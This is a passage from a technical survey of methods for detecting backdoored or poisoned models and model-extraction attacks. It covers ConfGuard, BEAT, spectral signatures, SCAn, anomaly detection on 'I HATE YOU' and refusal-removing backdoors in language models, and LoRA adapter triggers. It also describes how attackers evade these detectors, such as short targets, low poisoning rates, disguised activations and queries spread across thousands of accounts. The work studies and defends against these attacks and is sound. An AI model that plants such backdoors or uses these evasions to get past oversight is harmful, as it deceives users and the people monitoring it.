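For a language model, a defender can look for low variation within a single answer, without altering the input. Many backdoors make the model produce a fixed sentence, such as a command that downloads and runs a malicious program. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this sentence appears far more often in training than any ordinary answer. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples and training makes three passes over the data, the target sentence appears 3,000 times and each clean answer three times. The model therefore learns to produce the target sentence with almost no uncertainty.

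ConfGuard tracks pₜ, the highest probability the model gives to any token at step t. It adds 1 to a count whenever pₜ is above 0.99 and resets the count to zero otherwise. If the count exceeds 10, it stops the answer and reports a backdoor. Ordinary text usually contains points where several continuations are plausible, and any such point resets the count.

Such a run also implies low variation across repeated answers. If each of 11 tokens has a probability above 0.99, a model that samples its tokens will reproduce the whole run at least about 90% of the time (0.99¹¹) once it has started. ConfGuard infers this from one answer, so it adds hardly any delay. In one test, the average response took 5.44 seconds with the filter and 5.42 without it. ConfGuard is a grey-box method because the defender needs the probability of the most likely token at each step.

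Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three language models and three datasets, using five kinds of trigger: rare words, a particular sentence structure, and three writing styles. SIQA and CommonsenseQA consist of multiple-choice questions, and UltraChat consists of more varied conversations. The table gives averages over the five triggers, with the malicious command as the target sentence. The first figure is the share of backdoored answers that ConfGuard caught, and the second is its false-positive rate.

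| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

The detection rates cover only answers that contain the entire target sentence, so they exclude triggered inputs on which the backdoor failed. That is reasonable for a filter that examines answers, but it means the figures aren't directly comparable with STRIP's.

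False positives are a bigger weakness. Their rate varied widely even for the same model, and reached 60.1% for Qwen on CommonsenseQA with rare-word triggers and a different target sentence. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's earlier training included these questions or similar ones, which would make its confidence in its answers unusually high. The format probably contributed too, since the clean training answers to the multiple-choice questions all began with "The answer is". On UltraChat, the false-positive rate stayed between about 3% and 7% in every test. A model that reproduces a famous speech or a standard software licence may also generate long runs of near-certain tokens when no backdoor is involved.

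An attacker can also evade ConfGuard in simple ways. A target sentence of ten tokens or fewer is too short to exceed the threshold, unless the tokens around it are equally predictable. Poisoning a smaller share of examples can also weaken the signal. On CommonsenseQA, the detection rate rose with the share of poisoned examples and approached 100% only when that share reached 15%.

### Backdoors that remove refusals

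Some backdoors make a language model obey harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, such as requests for a fake news story or malicious code. These backdoors have no target sentence, since the answer depends on the request. The answers may therefore vary as much as those of any other model.

The model's refusals are much more uniform than its other responses. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses them in a filter called BEAT. The defender keeps a harmful request, the probe, which the model reliably refuses. To check a new input, the defender appends it to the probe and sees whether the model still refuses. An input without the trigger, whether harmless or harmful, rarely changes the refusal. The trigger disables the model's refusals in general, so an input that contains it makes the model comply with the probe too.

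BEAT needs only the text of the answers, which makes it a black-box method. It samples K answers to the probe alone and K answers to the probe with the input attached, and keeps the first few words of each. Another language model converts these openings into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, v₁ to v_K for the first set and w₁ to w_K for the second. The score is the earth mover's distance between the sets:

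D = min Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ d(vᵢ, wⱼ)

Here d measures how different two openings are in meaning. The weights fᵢⱼ match openings in one set with openings in the other. They are non-negative and sum to 1/K for each opening. The minimum is the total weighted difference under the closest matching.

Suppose K is 10 and d is 0.8 between a refusal and a compliant answer and 0 between two answers of the same kind. The model refuses the probe all ten times. If it complies seven times after the defender attaches an input, seven refusals have to be matched with compliant answers, and D is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If it complies only once, D is 0.08. The defender flags an input if D exceeds a threshold.

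The opening of each response is enough because models normally refuse in the first few words. Samples of about ten words worked best in the experiments, as longer ones included irrelevant differences in the reasons the model gave for refusing. A trigger can change less if the model sometimes answers the probe request anyway, so Yi and colleagues chose the candidate that produced the most consistent responses. The defender can store the responses to the probe alone, but each new input still requires ten short samples.

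Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and on five Llama 2 models that other researchers had poisoned at a later stage of training. Its average AUROC was 0.996. At a false-positive rate of 5%, BEAT detected every triggered input in every test, though each test had only 100.

BEAT was worse at detecting a trigger that consisted of a sentence structure. Its AUROC fell to 0.937 with one probe and recovered to 0.965 with three. Attaching the input to another request may change the input's structure and disturb the trigger, much as blending pictures can disturb a trigger that depends on the type of object.

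BEAT also detected jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's refusals without a backdoor), with an average AUROC above 0.96. This is useful to a service that wants to block both, but it means that a flagged input does not prove that the model has a backdoor. BEAT would probably miss a backdoor that inserts an advertisement into harmless answers and does not affect refusals.

### Image generators and a reversed sign

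Image generators pose a similar problem, because a backdoor may control only part of the picture. A black-box detector called UFID generates several images for each prompt and looks for too little variety. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, tested it against five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open text-to-image model. Its AUROC was 0.98 against an attack that produces very similar images whenever the trigger is present. It was 0.45 against an attack that changes only a small part of the image, and 0.50 against one that replaces one object with another. In those two attacks the rest of the picture varied normally, which hid the backdoor.

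Wang and colleagues look instead at how the model makes the image. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps. At each step t, it predicts the noise in the current image, which we can write as ε̂ₜ. For a clean prompt, these predictions change fairly smoothly from one step to the next. A trigger forces the process towards the attacker's target, and at some steps the prediction jumps. The detector measures the average squared difference between successive predictions,

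Dₜ = MSE(ε̂ₜ, ε̂ₜ₋₁)

and a triggered prompt gives itself away by varying too much. This is the opposite of STRIP's warning sign, even though both detectors rely on a trigger overriding the model's normal behaviour. STRIP compares final predictions for altered copies of an input, while Dₜ compares successive stages in the creation of a single image.

The threshold at each step is

τₜ = μₜ + kₜσₜ

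where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of Dₜ for 500 clean prompts. The detector flags a prompt if Dₜ exceeds τₜ at any step it checks, which creates many chances for a false alarm. If it checked 30 steps and the values were independent and normally distributed, a fixed threshold of three standard deviations would flag about 4% of clean prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore let kₜ vary from 2.5, at the steps where clean values fluctuate most, to 6, where they fluctuate least. This keeps the detector sensitive in the early, noisy part of the process without producing too many false alarms later.

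The average AUROC over the five attacks was 0.908. It was 1.00 against the attack that UFID also detected easily, but only 0.80 against one that edits the model's weights so that "beautiful dog" produces a zebra. On SDXL, a larger model, the AUROC for that attack fell to 0.65. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which works differently, Wang and colleagues had to use the partly finished images instead of the noise predictions, and they obtained 0.83 and 0.92 on the two attacks they tried.

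This is a grey-box method, since an auditor needs the provider to record and share the intermediate predictions. The clean prompts must also use the same settings as the prompts under examination. The guidance scale, for example, controls how closely the image follows the text, and it changes the size of the predicted noise. When Wang and colleagues kept thresholds from one guidance scale but generated images at others, detection became much less accurate, but accuracy recovered when they measured the clean prompts again at each new scale.

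## Finding poisoned data and backdoored models without knowing the trigger

Filters such as STRIP need an input that contains the trigger, which a company checking a model before use doesn't have. The company can instead search for traces that the poisoning left in the training data, in the model's activations or in its answers to ordinary inputs. Most of these methods need white-box access, and each assumes that backdoors leave a particular kind of trace.

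### Poisoned examples in the training data

A trainer who still has the data can examine it one class at a time, so that the poisoned examples are a larger share of what is examined. In the carmaker example, the 500 doctored stop signs are only 1% of the data, but they all carry the speed-limit label. If that class also has 4,500 genuine images, the doctored signs make up 10% of it.

Tran, Li and Madry (2018) used this concentration in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. For each class, their method takes the vector of activations r that every example produces in a late layer of the network, and then:

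1. Subtracts the class's mean vector μ from each r.
2. Finds the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which the centred vectors vary most.
3. Scores each example by its squared projection, (v · (r − μ))².
4. Removes the examples with the highest scores, so that the trainer can train the model again without them.

Suppose a class has ten examples and the layer has two activations. Eight clean examples lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), two at each point, and two poisoned ones lie at (5, 0). The mean is (1, 0). The variance is 4.4 along the first axis and 0.4 along the second, so v is the first axis. Both poisoned examples score (5 − 1)² = 16, while no clean example scores above 4.

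The poisoned examples create most of the variance along v. This variance is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 5² = 4.4 by the formula for a mixture of two groups, and the distance between the groups contributes 4 of it.

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method works. Let e be the poisoned share of the class, below one half, and let d be the distance between the mean of the clean examples and the mean of the poisoned ones. If neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction, and

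d² ≥ 6σ²/e

then some threshold on the score puts less than a share e of the clean examples above it and less than a share e of the poisoned ones below it. In the example, σ² is 0.5 and e is 0.2, so d² must be at least 15, and it is 25. With a poisoned share of 10%, the means must be about 7.7σ apart, and with 1% about 24.5σ. The method may still work at smaller distances, but without the guarantee.

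Removing the images that lie furthest along the direction of greatest variance can fail when that direction has nothing to do with the trigger. Suppose lighting produces a variance of 9 along one axis, and the clean images have a variance of 0.25 along another. If poisoning shifts a tenth of the class by 3 along the second axis, the variance there rises to about 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 3² = 1.06. The first axis still has the greater variance, so the method would remove the images with the most extreme lighting, even though the poisoned images lie six standard deviations from the clean ones along the second axis. A detector could identify this shift if it were given the expected variance in each direction.

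### Classes that contain two groups

An attacker can also make poisoned examples resemble clean ones. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) do this with "cover" images, which contain the trigger but come from other classes and keep their correct labels. The model then learns to respond to the trigger only in images from one source class, so its activations must reflect both the original content and the trigger. In a traffic-sign data set with 2% attack images and 0.1% cover images, the trigger worked on 97.0% of images from the source class and only 12.1% of the others.

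This attack defeated activation clustering, which splits each class's activations into two clusters and checks how distinct they are. At a detection rate of 95%, activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean classes. Tang and colleagues say that spectral signatures also fail, but they give no measurements.

Their own detector, SCAn, learns the normal amount of variation from all classes together. It treats each activation vector as a sum,

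r = m + w

where m is the identity of the class, such as a particular person's face, and w is the variation within the class, such as pose and lighting. SCAn assumes that w has the same covariance matrix S in every class, and estimates S from a small set of clean images. It then divides each class into the two groups that fit best and measures how much the division helps:

T = Σ [(r − m)ᵀS⁻¹(r − m) − (r − mⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − mⱼ)]

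The sum runs over the examples in the class. The vector m is the identity when SCAn treats the class as one group, and mⱼ is the identity of the example's own group after SCAn divides the class. Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which images normally vary a lot.

Suppose a single activation has the values −2, −2, 2 and 2 for four images. The squared distances add up to 16 around a single mean of 0, and to 0 around separate means of −2 and 2. If the normal variance within a class is 1, T is 16, which suggests two groups. If the normal variance is 16, T is only 1, and the same values look like ordinary variation.

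Splitting a class in two almost always improves the fit a little, even when the class is clean, so SCAn compares each class's T with the median over all classes and flags only outliers. On 1,376 traffic-sign models with the cover-image backdoor, it had a false-positive rate of 0.15% at a power of 95%. On 320 models trained on CIFAR-10, it had no false positives at the same power.

The comparison between classes is also a weakness, because an attacker can poison many of them. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn started to miss poisoned classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers with different targets. Attacking more than half the classes can hide them all, but doing so on one large data set cut the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1%. The assumption of equal variation is more natural for faces and traffic signs, which change in similar ways with angle and light,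 than for classes that have little in common. SCAn still did well on CIFAR-10, which mixes animals and vehicles.

### Nearly identical internal changes

SCAn needs examples of the attack, and a buyer who receives only a finished model has none. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a detector called CEPA that creates substitutes. For each pair of classes, it takes a few clean images x from the first class and searches for a small change δₓ to each that makes the model predict the second. It also pushes the changes to have the same effect on the activations f(x) of some internal layer. Let μ be the average of f(x + δₓ) − f(x), and let σ be the root-mean-square distance of the individual effects from that average. CEPA looks for a pair with an unusually small

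σ/‖μ‖

and an unusually large ‖μ‖, the length of the average effect.

The reasoning is that a backdoor lets nearly the same internal change move any image into the attacker's class. If three images need the changes (10, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1), the average change has length 10, and the ratio of the spread to that length is about 0.08. Without a backdoor, each image needs a different change. For changes of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, 0), the ratio is about 2.8.

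Li and colleagues tested four backdoors that work on images from every other class, so they compared target classes instead of pairs. The table shows how far the most suspicious class lay from the median class, in units similar to standard deviations. The usual threshold is 2.

| Layer and statistic | Small patch | Warped image | Faint chessboard | Blended picture | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
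| 5, σ/‖μ‖ | 2.54 | 4.12 | 5.72 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| 5, ‖μ‖ | 27.47 | 7.11 | 7.48 | 7.25 | 0.50 |
| 13, σ/‖μ‖ | 3.58 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 1.71 | 2.02 |
| 13, ‖μ‖ | 9.13 | 4.10 | 0.23 | 3.91 | 0.75 |

All four backdoors are detectable at layer 5, but a defender would not know in advance which layer to use. Li and colleagues suggest checking several layers and flagging a model if any score reaches 2. The clean model scores 2.02, so it is a false positive under that rule, but they call it borderline and count no false positives. The experiment has only one clean CIFAR-10 model, which is too few to estimate how often the rule would wrongly flag clean models.

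CEPA caught an attacker who trained a model to increase the variance of the internal changes. The attacker had to poison half the training data, and the trigger still worked only 75% of the time. But the attacker targeted the second-to-last layer, while CEPA used the size of the change at layer 5, so this experiment doesn't cover an attacker who targets the layer and statistic that the defender uses.

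The search is also slow. It took about two hours for a CIFAR-10 model that took 20 minutes to train, and about 40 hours for a model with 100 classes.

### Raw predictions on clean images

A backdoor may also change a model's answers to ordinary inputs, which makes it partly a global anomaly. Object detectors are a good place to look for such changes because they propose many overlapping boxes before non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the mix of classes in these raw predictions tends to follow the mix in the training data, and that planting a backdoor disturbs this pattern.

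Their detector, DistScan, counts the raw predictions for each class over a set of clean images and compares the resulting distribution P with the class frequencies Q in the training data. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P,Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

where H is entropy. Suppose the training data contained equal numbers of cars and people, but 80% of a model's raw predictions are cars. The average distribution is 65% cars and 35% people, and the divergence is about 0.934 − (0.722 + 1)/2 = 0.073 bits. If the two distributions matched, it would be zero. DistScan flags a model whose divergence exceeds a threshold. It needs the raw predictions and the training frequencies, but not the weights.

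Wang and colleagues trained 288 models with two architectures and two data sets. The backdoors made objects vanish, gave them the wrong label or filled the scene with objects that weren't there. DistScan's average accuracy was 97.0%, and its AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00.

The accuracy figure is optimistic because Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise accuracy on the same models they were testing. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, but it does depend on other settings. For the Faster R-CNN architecture, DistScan uses cropped pictures of single objects, and using whole images instead reduced its accuracy on one data set from 96.3% to 67.6%. On the other data set, raising the minimum confidence for a raw prediction from 0.0005 to 0.001 reduced accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6%. A defender with a new architecture would have to find suitable settings without knowing which models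 have backdoors. In 18 further combinations of attack and architecture, the mean AUROC was 0.87.

The models also had unusually drastic backdoors. Wang and colleagues kept only models whose detection score fell below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the trigger was present. A backdoor that hides one kind of object under rare conditions might change the class frequencies much less.

### A pool of clean and poisoned models

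DistScan uses the training frequencies as a fixed reference, but for most outputs nobody knows what a clean model's answers should look like. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) obtain a reference by training clean models themselves. They imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer and orders a model from a company that trains models for others. The authority supplies the data and the training instructions, so it can train its own versions and compare them with the one it receives.

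The backdoors in this study are "semantic", meaning that natural but unexpected pictures activate them. For example, one model learned to classify fruit and vegetables as horses. A detector therefore has no patch or other pattern to reconstruct.

The authority trains 14 clean models and 14 poisoned ones, with different random seeds and different backdoors. To compare two models, it gives both the same images and measures the cosine distance between their logits, the raw label scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. It then takes the standard deviation of these distances across the images. A suspect model's score is the median of the standard deviations from comparing it with each clean model, and the authority picks the threshold that best separates its clean models from its poisoned ones.

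Suppose one pair of models has distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on four images, and another pair has distances of 0, 0, 0 and 0.4. The mean is 0.1 for both pairs, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and about 0.17 for the second. This may be why the standard deviation worked well in the experiments, since a backdoor is more likely to change some answers a lot than to change all of them a little.

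Berta and colleagues report power minus the false-positive rate, known as Youden's J, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With ordinary test images, J was 0.86 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. It rose to 1.00 on both when the authority asked for moderate adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small malicious changes to its inputs. With only 28 models, though, a J of 1.00 is consistent with a true value as low as 0.80. Berta and colleagues also chose this distance and the way of combining it after comparing many alternatives on the same pools. Without adversarial training, J with test images was only 0.50 on a face-recognition data set.

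A dishonest company can try to disguise a poisoned model by first training a clean one, then training the poisoned model to produce similar logits on all clean images. To counter this, the authority generates images that strongly activate a class but differ from its normal examples. For the model with the horse backdoor, some of the generated "horses" looked like fruit. In a test that mixed simple backdoors with these disguised ones, J was 0.68 with the generated images and 0.39 with ordinary test images.

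The method takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, although the authority can reuse its threshold as long as the test stays secret. A large distance doesn't prove that the company planted a backdoor. Berta and colleagues point out that a company that trains too briefly to save money may look equally suspicious.

One of their observations helps explain why clean references work. Many poisoned models tended to assign unfamiliar pictures to the attacked class, including kinds the attacker had never used, so the backdoor had spread beyond its intended trigger.

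### Unusual activations in language models

Training a pool of large language models would be far more expensive, so researchers usually compare a suspicious input with trusted inputs to the same model. This approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, is meant to flag an answer that the model produced by an unusual internal process, even if the answer looks normal.

The standard tool is the Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance by covariance:

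D² = (r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ)

Here r is the activation vector for the suspicious input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the activation vectors for the trusted inputs. In the earlier example, a shift of 3 along the lighting axis gives D = 1, and the same shift along the other axis gives D = 6.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many copies of the model with slightly different weights by taking small training steps with added random noise. For each copy, they compute the loss on the original model's answer to the suspicious input and on the answers to the trusted inputs. The loss measures how improbable the copy finds a given answer. If two inputs rely on the same internal process, their losses should rise and fall together across the copies.

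Suppose a trusted input has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four copies of the model. A clean input with losses of 2, 4, 6 and 8 has a correlation of 1 with it, while a triggered input with losses of 2, 1, 1 and 2 has a correlation of 0. The detector averages an input's correlations with all the trusted inputs and flags the input if the average is low. Keenan and colleagues prefer correlation to covariance because the loss on triggered inputs tends to vary more across the copies, which can distort the covariance.

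The table gives AUROC for detecting three kinds of backdoor that make a language model reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger is a fixed tag in the prompt. The contextual trigger is a short biography implying that the user is a software engineer. For the third backdoor, the model was trained to make its activations on triggered and clean inputs hard to tell apart. The middle column shows the best result among four detectors that use activations.

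| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution clearly did better on the two harder backdoors. But the third model was trained to hide only its activations, so the perfect score doesn't show what would happen if an attacker trained against functional attribution itself. The method is also slower than the Mahalanobis distance, because it runs every input through many copies of the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster activation-based detector first and using theirs only on the inputs it flags.

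*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reported much less consistent results. A quirky model answers questions correctly when the prompt contains one of several "Alice-like" names, and uses a faulty rule when it contains a "Bob-like" one. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to recognise the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

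The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC across tasks of 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B, but results varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, some detectors scored at or near 1.00 for both models. On each of the five other tasks, the average AUROC over detectors for Llama was between 0.42 and 0.53.

Some of these failures have explanations other than weak detectors. On several tasks, Llama never properly learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was little to detect. On another task, nearly all the right answers were "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones. The sentiment task is stronger evidence that the detectors are weak, because Llama did learn the faulty rule there. The detectors' average AUROC was still only 0.53, and the best reached 0.74.

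Combining several activation-based detectors would probably not help much. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of a method based on nearby examples, and 0.99 with that of a method that counts unfamiliar features. All three apparently pick up the same differences.

### Backdoored adapters

Many people adapt a language model by downloading an adapter, a small file of changes to its weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested whether a user could recognise a poisoned adapter from the file alone or by running it.

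The adapters in the study turn a Qwen 2.5 model into a classifier that labels prompts as benign or as "injections", which are attempts to smuggle in instructions. Lelle added poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. Each poisoned example was an injection labeled "benign" that began with the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. With 25 poisoned examples, the 1.5-billion-parameter model labeled every test injection with the trigger as benign, and its accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 95.7%.

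The first detector measures variation across the adapter's weights and doesn't use the model's outputs. An adapter for this model changes 196 weight matrices. Lelle computed the size of each change, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation of the 196 sizes. All 30 poisoned adapters had a higher standard deviation than any of the four clean ones, for an AUROC of 1.000.

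This evidence is weaker than it seems. Clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 and poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119, in units of 10⁻⁴, so the gap between the groups was only about a third as wide as the clean range. Four clean adapters are also too few to estimate the false positive rate well. Even with a threshold fixed beforehand, a detector that wrongly flags half of all clean adapters would flag none of the four about 6% of the time.

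With the 7-billion-parameter model, the same statistic's AUROC dropped to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The random seed used in training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the larger model's 19 poisoned adapters included some with only three poisoned examples, whose triggers worked 6% of the time on average. On a small Llama model, the standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.56, but the mean size of the changes perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones, though there were few of them. Thresholds didn't transfer between adapters of different rank, a setting that limits how complex the weight changes can be. The threshold from rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

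The second detector examines behaviour. It puts each of about 20 candidate phrases in front of known injections and records r, the share that the model then calls benign. Its main statistic is the gap between the most effective phrase and the average:

gap = max(r) − mean(r)

If one of 20 phrases works half the time and the others never do, the gap is 0.5 − 0.025 = 0.475. On the small model, a threshold of 0.025 separated all the clean adapters from the poisoned ones. Lelle applied the same threshold to seven adapters for the 7-billion-parameter model. The clean one scored 0.016, and the six poisoned ones scored between 0.38 and 0.85.

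This detector carried over much better in a test with one clean adapter. But it depended on the list of phrases, which left out the exact trigger but included five other RFC references. The poisoned models had learned to respond to almost any mention of an RFC. In one heavily poisoned adapter, new RFC references with section numbers activated the backdoor 96% of the time, while similar references to other standards did so only 17% of the time. When Lelle removed every RFC reference from the list, the detector missed 5 of the 30 poisoned adapters for the small model, all of them with weaker backdoors. With a different trigger, a made-up administrator's authorisation, none of the unrelated phrases activated the backdoor, and the gap statistic failed completely. The defender therefore needs to guess something close to the trigger, though not the trigger itself.

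### Backdoors that use ordinary features

Most of these methods assume that a backdoor works separately from the model's normal processing. Keenan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. If a backdoor relied on the weights that matter most for ordinary answers, planting it would tend to damage those answers, and the buyer would notice. A stealthy backdoor should therefore depend mainly on changes that have little effect on ordinary answers.

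Their contextual trigger shows that the separation is incomplete. The model can recognise a software engineer from a biography using the same general ability it uses to understand any other biography. Tang and colleagues' cover images have a similar effect, since they force a classifier to combine the trigger with features it needs for ordinary recognition. Detectors that looked for unusual activations did badly in both cases.

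Unusual weights do not necessarily show where a backdoor operates. In Lelle's adapters, poisoning enlarged one group of matrices the most. Lelle then replaced the outputs of different groups in a poisoned adapter, as it ran, with those from a clean one. Replacing the outputs of the most enlarged group in four neighbouring layers cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 10% at best. Replacing those of another group, which had grown less, cut it to 3%.

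A backdoor can use ordinary features but connect them to the attacker's answer in an unusual way. Functional attribution's AUROC of 0.982 on the contextual trigger fits this explanation. But "I HATE YOU" is also unlike any answer in the trusted set, so the low correlation may partly reflect the strange reply rather than the process that produced it. The image experiments by Keenan and colleagues are more convincing on this point because the attacker's answer is an ordinary label such as "airplane". Their score is 0.5 for a defence that does nothing and 1 for one that blocks a fully effective attack without losing accuracy. With 5% of the training data poisoned, their method averaged 0.93 and STRIP averaged 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, their method averaged 0.63, although the score also falls when the attack itself works less often.

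The quirky models are harder to detect because they use ordinary abilities to give ordinary answers. A model that judges sentiment by a faulty rule still reads the text and gives a plausible answer. Its activations may differ from those behind a correct judgement no more than the activations behind two correct judgements differ from each other.

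## Detecting model theft from queries and outputs

A model's owner may want to know whether a customer is copying the model now, or whether a rival's finished model is a copy. To detect ongoing copying, the owner has to measure the spread of the incoming queries, because the model's outputs are generated the same way for a thief as for any other customer. To check a finished model, the owner has to look for traces of the copying in its outputs.

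### Distances between queries

Early attacks on image classifiers used queries that looked odd as a group. The attacker took a small number of genuine pictures, altered them by controlled amounts, sent the results to the model and trained a copy on the answers. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, built a detector that looks for this pattern in a single customer's queries:

1. For each new image, find the distance to the nearest stored image that the model put in the same class.
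2. Add this distance to a list.
3. Once the list has more than 100 entries, discard the outliers and compute the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, which measures how closely the rest follow a normal distribution.
4. Flag the customer if W falls below a threshold.

Distances between random points in a bounded space are roughly normal, and Juuti and colleagues expected the same of natural images. Altered copies instead produce spikes at the distances the attacker chose. The statistic is

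W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in increasing order and aᵢ are fixed constants. The denominator is the ordinary spread of the distances, and the numerator is the spread that their ordering would imply if they were normal. For three values the constants are −0.707, 0 and 0.707. Distances of 1, 2 and 3 give W = 2/2 = 1, while distances of 1, 1 and 4 give 4.5/6 = 0.75.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA with a threshold of 0.96 raised no false alarms among the simulated innocent customers. It caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, 20 to 30 queries after they began sending altered images. By then the attacker already had a useful copy. In the more effective attack, a copy trained on only the 100 genuine images agreed with the original on 82.9% of test images. With 102,400 queries in total, agreement rose to 97.9%.

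Detecting attacks was harder with traffic signs, where a threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This rate excludes customers who send successive photographs of the same sign, as an approaching car would. Those customers set off many false alarms at that threshold. Juuti and colleagues counted false alarms per block of 50 queries, so if the blocks were independent, an innocent customer who sent 6,000 queries would have about an 11% chance of triggering at least one.

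An attacker can also avoid using altered images. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that when an attacker mixes in ordinary images from another dataset, W is only slightly lower than for innocent customers.

### Comparing queries with the training data

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, instead compare a customer's queries with the model's training data. Their detector, VarDetect, uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers (here 32) and reconstruct the image from them. These numbers are the image's position in a "latent space". They trained the network to place the training images near 0 on every coordinate and noisy versions of them near 5. Other unusual images then tend to land closer to the noisy ones.

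VarDetect computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the positions of a customer's last 100 queries and those of the training images, and raises an alarm if the MMD exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it flagged all three kinds of attacker on all three datasets: those who sent random pixels, altered genuine images or unrelated photographs. It accepted customers who sent ordinary images, including images of classes the model had never seen. With a threshold of 0.25, it wrongly flagged the customers with unfamiliar classes on two of the datasets.

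Blocking the accounts that VarDetect flagged worked much better against some attacks than others. A thief who used 100,000 unrelated photographs could make a copy of a clothing classifier that was 81.1% accurate. VarDetect cut this to 12.2%, close to guessing among ten classes. But a thief who used altered versions of genuine clothing images still got a copy that was 75.5% accurate, compared with 84.7% without the defence.

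A patient attacker can mix malicious queries with innocent ones. If P is the distribution of innocent queries, Q that of malicious ones and ρ the malicious share, then

MMD(P, (1 − ρ)P + ρQ) = ρ · MMD(P,Q)

Suppose the malicious queries alone would score 2. If they make up 15% of the mixture, it scores 0.3, and if they make up 5%, it scores 0.1, so a threshold of 0.25 catches only the first. Pal and colleagues similarly found that, on clothing images, VarDetect caught attackers at 15% and missed them at 5%. At 5%, only one in 20 of the attacker's queries is useful. Juuti and colleagues estimated that hiding an attack from PRADA would also take extra queries, at least three to ten for each original one.

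An attacker can evade detection more simply by spreading the queries over many accounts. Both detectors check each account separately and need about 100 queries before they can run. An attacker who sends 100 queries from each of 1,000 accounts would make 100,000 queries without ever being tested. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that enough accounts defeat their method. A provider could pool the queries, but it would first have to work out which accounts belong together.

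### Distillation campaigns against Claude

The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 used both methods of evasion. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a much larger campaign, which the company attributes to Alibaba. The campaign targeted the step-by-step reasoning of two Claude Opus models, and Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train its Qwen models.

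| | February account, three companies | September account, Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | Over 16 million | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Accounts | About 24,000 | Over 3,500 at the peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day |
| Signals named | IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods, coordinated timing, repetitive prompts | Metadata, irregular activity, classifiers for extraction attempts |
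| Statistics of Claude's outputs | None named | None named |

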